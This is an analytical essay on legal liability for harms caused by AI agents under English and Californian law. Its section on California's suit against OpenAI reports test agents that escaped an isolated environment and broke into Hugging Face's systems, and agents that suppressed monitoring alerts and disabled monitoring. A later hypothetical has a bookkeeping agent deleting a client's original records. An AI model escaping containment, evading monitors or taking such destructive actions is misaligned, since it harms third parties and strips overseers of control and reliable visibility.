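The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has made the fullest official attempt to apply ordinary law to these problems. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers unintentional harm. The drafters, Lavy, Munden and colleagues, include Jacob Turner, who advised the lawyer for Uber's drivers in Amsterdam. The taskforce published the statement on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT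 legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, but they will probably consult it because they have decided so few cases of this kind.

The taskforce reasons that an AI system cannot be liable because it is not a legal person, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy or use it. If an AI system causes harm while acting autonomously, the taskforce thinks its developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, liability depends largely on the system's abilities and autonomy, and on the supervision that someone exercised "or should have".

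Poor monitoring can make a company liable. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists failing to supervise a system or verify its output among the possible grounds for negligence.

Vicarious liability is harder to apply because it makes an employer answer for someone else's legal wrong, and software cannot commit one. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* explains that an organisation can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses an AI tool carelessly, but generally not for the tool itself. This kind of claim fails if an AI agent makes a mistake that no employee could have caught.

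"Non-delegable" duties are an exception, because a company cannot escape them by giving the work to someone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) mentions a hospital's duty to treat patients safely and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. A hospital that used an agent to schedule treatment would probably be liable for the agent's mistakes even if it had chosen and supervised the agent carefully.

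Proving what caused the harm can also be difficult. Suppose a faulty agent, an overloaded rota and an inattentive employee each contributed to a loss, but none was necessary or sufficient to cause it. English law sometimes lets a claimant succeed by proving that a breach "materially contributed" to the damage, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle to exclude AI cases. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, makes a similar point about tort law more generally, comparing the uncertainty to medical malpractice, where courts often have to decide whether different treatment would have saved a patient who might not have recovered anyway.

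Monitoring can increase a company's risk of liability for defamation. Mishcon de Reya reports that someone who manually reviews AI output before publication is more likely to count as its publisher. But a company gains little by publishing everything unread, because the taskforce gives the same weight to deliberately using AI to publish statements in the course of business.

Some people harmed by AI agents will get no compensation. British product liability, which doesn't require fault, applies mainly to AI built into physical products. The taskforce accepts that if an agent is only software and nobody was careless, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't apply in Britain, where the Law Commission is reviewing the product liability rules.

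### Contracts made by software

American contract law has rules for "electronic agents" that long predate AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every US state has adopted, uses the term for a program that acts or responds without review by an individual. Two such programs can form a contract between their users even if no person knew of the programs' actions or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also upholds these contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

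The uniform act's drafters treated the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition to account for them.

If a company's AI purchasing agent orders 5,000 chairs instead of 50, the company will usually have a contract for 5,000, whether or not an employee watched the order go through. The company might escape the contract if the seller knew or should have known that the order was a mistake. The uniform act's rule on errors wouldn't help, because it protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's program.

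Courts have been similarly unwilling to let companies avoid responsibility for what their software tells people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had misinformed a grieving passenger about discounted fares, and the airline had to pay about C$650 in damages.

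"Agent" means something different in these rules than in the law of agency, where an agent is a person or company that acts for somebody else. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues also cite, a federal court in California let a claim proceed that treated a company selling applicant-screening software, not the software itself, as an employer's agent.

### California's ban on one defence

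In California, a company sued over harm allegedly caused by a poorly supervised AI agent cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars that defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI (Civil Code section 1714.46).

The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". The ban doesn't make anyone liable without fault, and a defendant may still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The California Civil Code also lets a defendant present evidence of other people's share of the fault. An AI developer could use this clause to argue that its customer's staff should have intervened. A jury might then have to judge how well someone monitored an agent, even though nobody had sued that person.

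The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's labour federation as a supporter and the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology group TechNet as opponents. The committee notes that existing law already imposes a general duty to take ordinary care in managing one's property. Courts might therefore have rejected the autonomy defence anyway, but claimants no longer have to argue about it.

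The section defines artificial intelligence but not "used". An employee who gives an agent a task has plainly used it. An employee who takes over a dashboard at the start of a shift and types nothing may not have used it, just as someone who monitors a car in Nevada without engaging the system is not its operator. This distinction has little practical effect yet, because the section removes a defence without creating a duty. The employee would still be liable only for carelessness.

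### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what its agents did during testing. In July, agents escaped from a test environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

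The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two OpenAI companies and allows for up to 100 further defendants, but names no employee. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks, and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. After the earlier Uber crash, by contrast, Arizona prosecuted the person supervising the car and cleared the company.

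The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two companies, the penalty would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting misleading statements separately, but the orders would probably matter more.

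OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesperson who says the company has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general, whose office accuses it of obstructing the investigation, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

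The case will test whether a state can hold a company responsible for failing to control its agents, but it may not settle much about compensation. Hugging Face is not the claimant, and the court could rule against OpenAI based only on the company's public statements. If the court considers the agents' conduct, the parties will probably dispute foreseeability, which a defendant can still contest even where AB 316 applies.

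Boone also reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI itself said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A person cannot be careless for missing an alert that never appeared, though the company may have been careless to rely on such alerts.

### An agent deletes a client's records

Suppose an English bookkeeping firm uses an agent to remove duplicate files from its clients' archives. Over four minutes, while an employee watches a dashboard, the agent deletes three years of a client's original invoices. The firm has no backup, and reconstructing the records costs the client £30,000.

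The client would normally sue the firm for breach of contract. English law implies a promise to carry out a service with reasonable care and skill, and a firm that let software delete original records without a backup probably broke that promise, whatever the employee did. The contract may cap the damages the client can recover.

The client would gain little by suing the employee, who probably couldn't pay. English courts also rarely hold someone liable for carelessness that causes only financial loss unless that person took on a responsibility to the claimant. An employee who has never dealt with the client will seldom have done so. The employee's conduct matters mainly as evidence of whether the firm took care. The table shows how changing one fact at a time affects the legal position.

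| Fact | Fairly settled | Argued by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The employee approved the deletion | Approving is an act, and a careless approval counts against the firm | How closely a person must read one request among hundreds |
| The employee saw the deletion and did nothing | The firm may discipline the employee, and the lapse counts against the firm | Whether the employee was operating the agent badly or breaching a separate duty to act |
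| The employee could not have seen it | The employee was not careless | How visible a company must make its agents' actions |
| The employee had no stop button | Nobody is careless for failing to do the impossible | Whether reasonable care requires a stop button |
| The person was self-employed | The person made the contract and has to pay | How much of the loss the person can recover from the developer |

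If the employee approved the step, the wording of the request matters. Anyone should have stopped at "Delete 4,112 original files; no backup found", but "Run clean-up step 14" gives a reader almost nothing to judge, so more of the blame belongs to whoever designed the request. A remote assistant who approves a robotaxi's path is in a similar position, but courts have not yet decided many cases on that either.

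If the employee saw the deletion and did nothing, their inaction caused only part of the loss. Suppose the files disappeared at a steady rate, each cost the same to reconstruct, and a competent person would have stopped the agent after one minute. The employee's inaction then caused three-quarters of the loss, or £22,500. The firm still owes the client the full £30,000, because it is also liable for the files deleted in the first minute.

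The result could change if the client's own staff were watching on a shared dashboard. The taskforce gives failure to intervene "when errors first emerged" as an example of contributory negligence, which reduces a claimant's damages. Here the client is the claimant, so the firm would pay less if the client's staff watched the errors emerge and didn't intervene.

An employee could not have seen the deletion if the dashboard showed only that the agent was "running". The firm would still have a weak argument if it claimed that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, since Willison treats deleting the wrong files as one of the two main dangers of coding agents. Blycha and colleagues go further and argue that a company ought to know about this kind of harm from published incidents, and that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. Their reasoning is convincing for deleted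 files but less so for a kind of harm that no agent has caused before.

Without a stop button, the employee could still have phoned a manager immediately, as the job would normally require. If the manager took five minutes to answer, the tool would already have deleted the records. The EU AI Act's stop-button rule would probably not cover a tool that only removes duplicate invoices, even if the firm were in the EU.

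A self-employed bookkeeper has no employer to pay damages in their place. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that careless users are likely to be liable for harm they could have foreseen. The bookkeeper could claim against the developer, but the developer's terms may limit what it owes. The developer could also point out that the bookkeeper ignored a warning or watched without intervening. The bookkeeper who watched the agent also chose it, set its task and promised the client a service, so it is much easier to call them its operator.

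### Who should answer for an agent?

One proposal is to base liability on how autonomous the AI system is. Pinsent Masons interprets the British statement to mean that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. Herbosch also wants liability rules to reflect how much control each person had. He contrasts a driver who chooses to use an automated car with a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved in their care.

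The difficulty is that autonomy is partly a setting. A user can have the same copy of Claude Code request approval for every step or for none. A developer could leave approvals on by default and blame anyone who turned them off, or have the agent send more requests than anyone could read and then claim that a human was in control. A court could rely on the logs rather than on how the system is labelled. The logs may show how many actions the agent took, how long the person had for each, and whether the stop button worked. A supervisor with one second per action had almost no control, whatever the settings were. But interpreting the logs would require experts, whose fees could easily exceed the £30,000 that the bookkeeper's client lost.

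Another approach is to attribute everything an agent does to the organisation that uses it. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* would extend vicarious liability to machines, so a company would be liable for its agent much as it is for an employee. Blycha and colleagues want a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company. They observe that many organisations have agents that management never approved and may not know about.

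Companies would object that they cannot prevent every mistake by a partly unpredictable system, and that strict liability would make useful agents too risky to deploy. Blycha and colleagues partly share this concern because they think companies first need a practical way to manage and insure the risk. The analogy with employees is also incomplete. Software cannot be careless, so a court would have to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless.

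Those objections are better reasons to cap liability or allow time to arrange insurance than to leave the loss with the victim. Employers cannot predict everything their staff will do either, and they have long insured against it. The bookkeeping firm chose the agent, profited from it and decided not to keep a backup, while the client did none of these things. Attribution works less well when the person held liable is self-employed and uninsured, because they may be unable to pay.

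The law could also give a named supervisor a personal duty, much as German law does for the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers an agent that commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal, perhaps by hiring people online who don't know that they are helping commit a crime. The agent has no guilty mind, and the user may not have intended any crime. Krook would make users personally responsible through strict liability where the risk is common knowledge, and would create offences for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards.

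Punishing someone who disables a safeguard is reasonable. Strict criminal liability for an ordinary user is much harder to defend, because it would punish even a person who had supervised the agent carefully. Unlike a pilot in command, who looks after one aircraft, a named employee would be formally responsible for thousands of actions with time to examine only a few, and would risk becoming a moral crumple zone.

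A narrower duty would avoid most of this. The supervisor would have to respond to alerts, stop an agent that was plainly causing harm, and report a workload that made supervision impossible. The law would punish only serious neglect, and the company would pay the victim either way. The company would also have someone responsible for noticing a loss of control before an outsider reported it. The duty would work only if supervisors could refuse an unsafe number of agents without losing their jobs. The EU's Platform Work Directive already protects people from dismissal for overriding a platform's automated decisions, but most people who supervise agents have no such protection.
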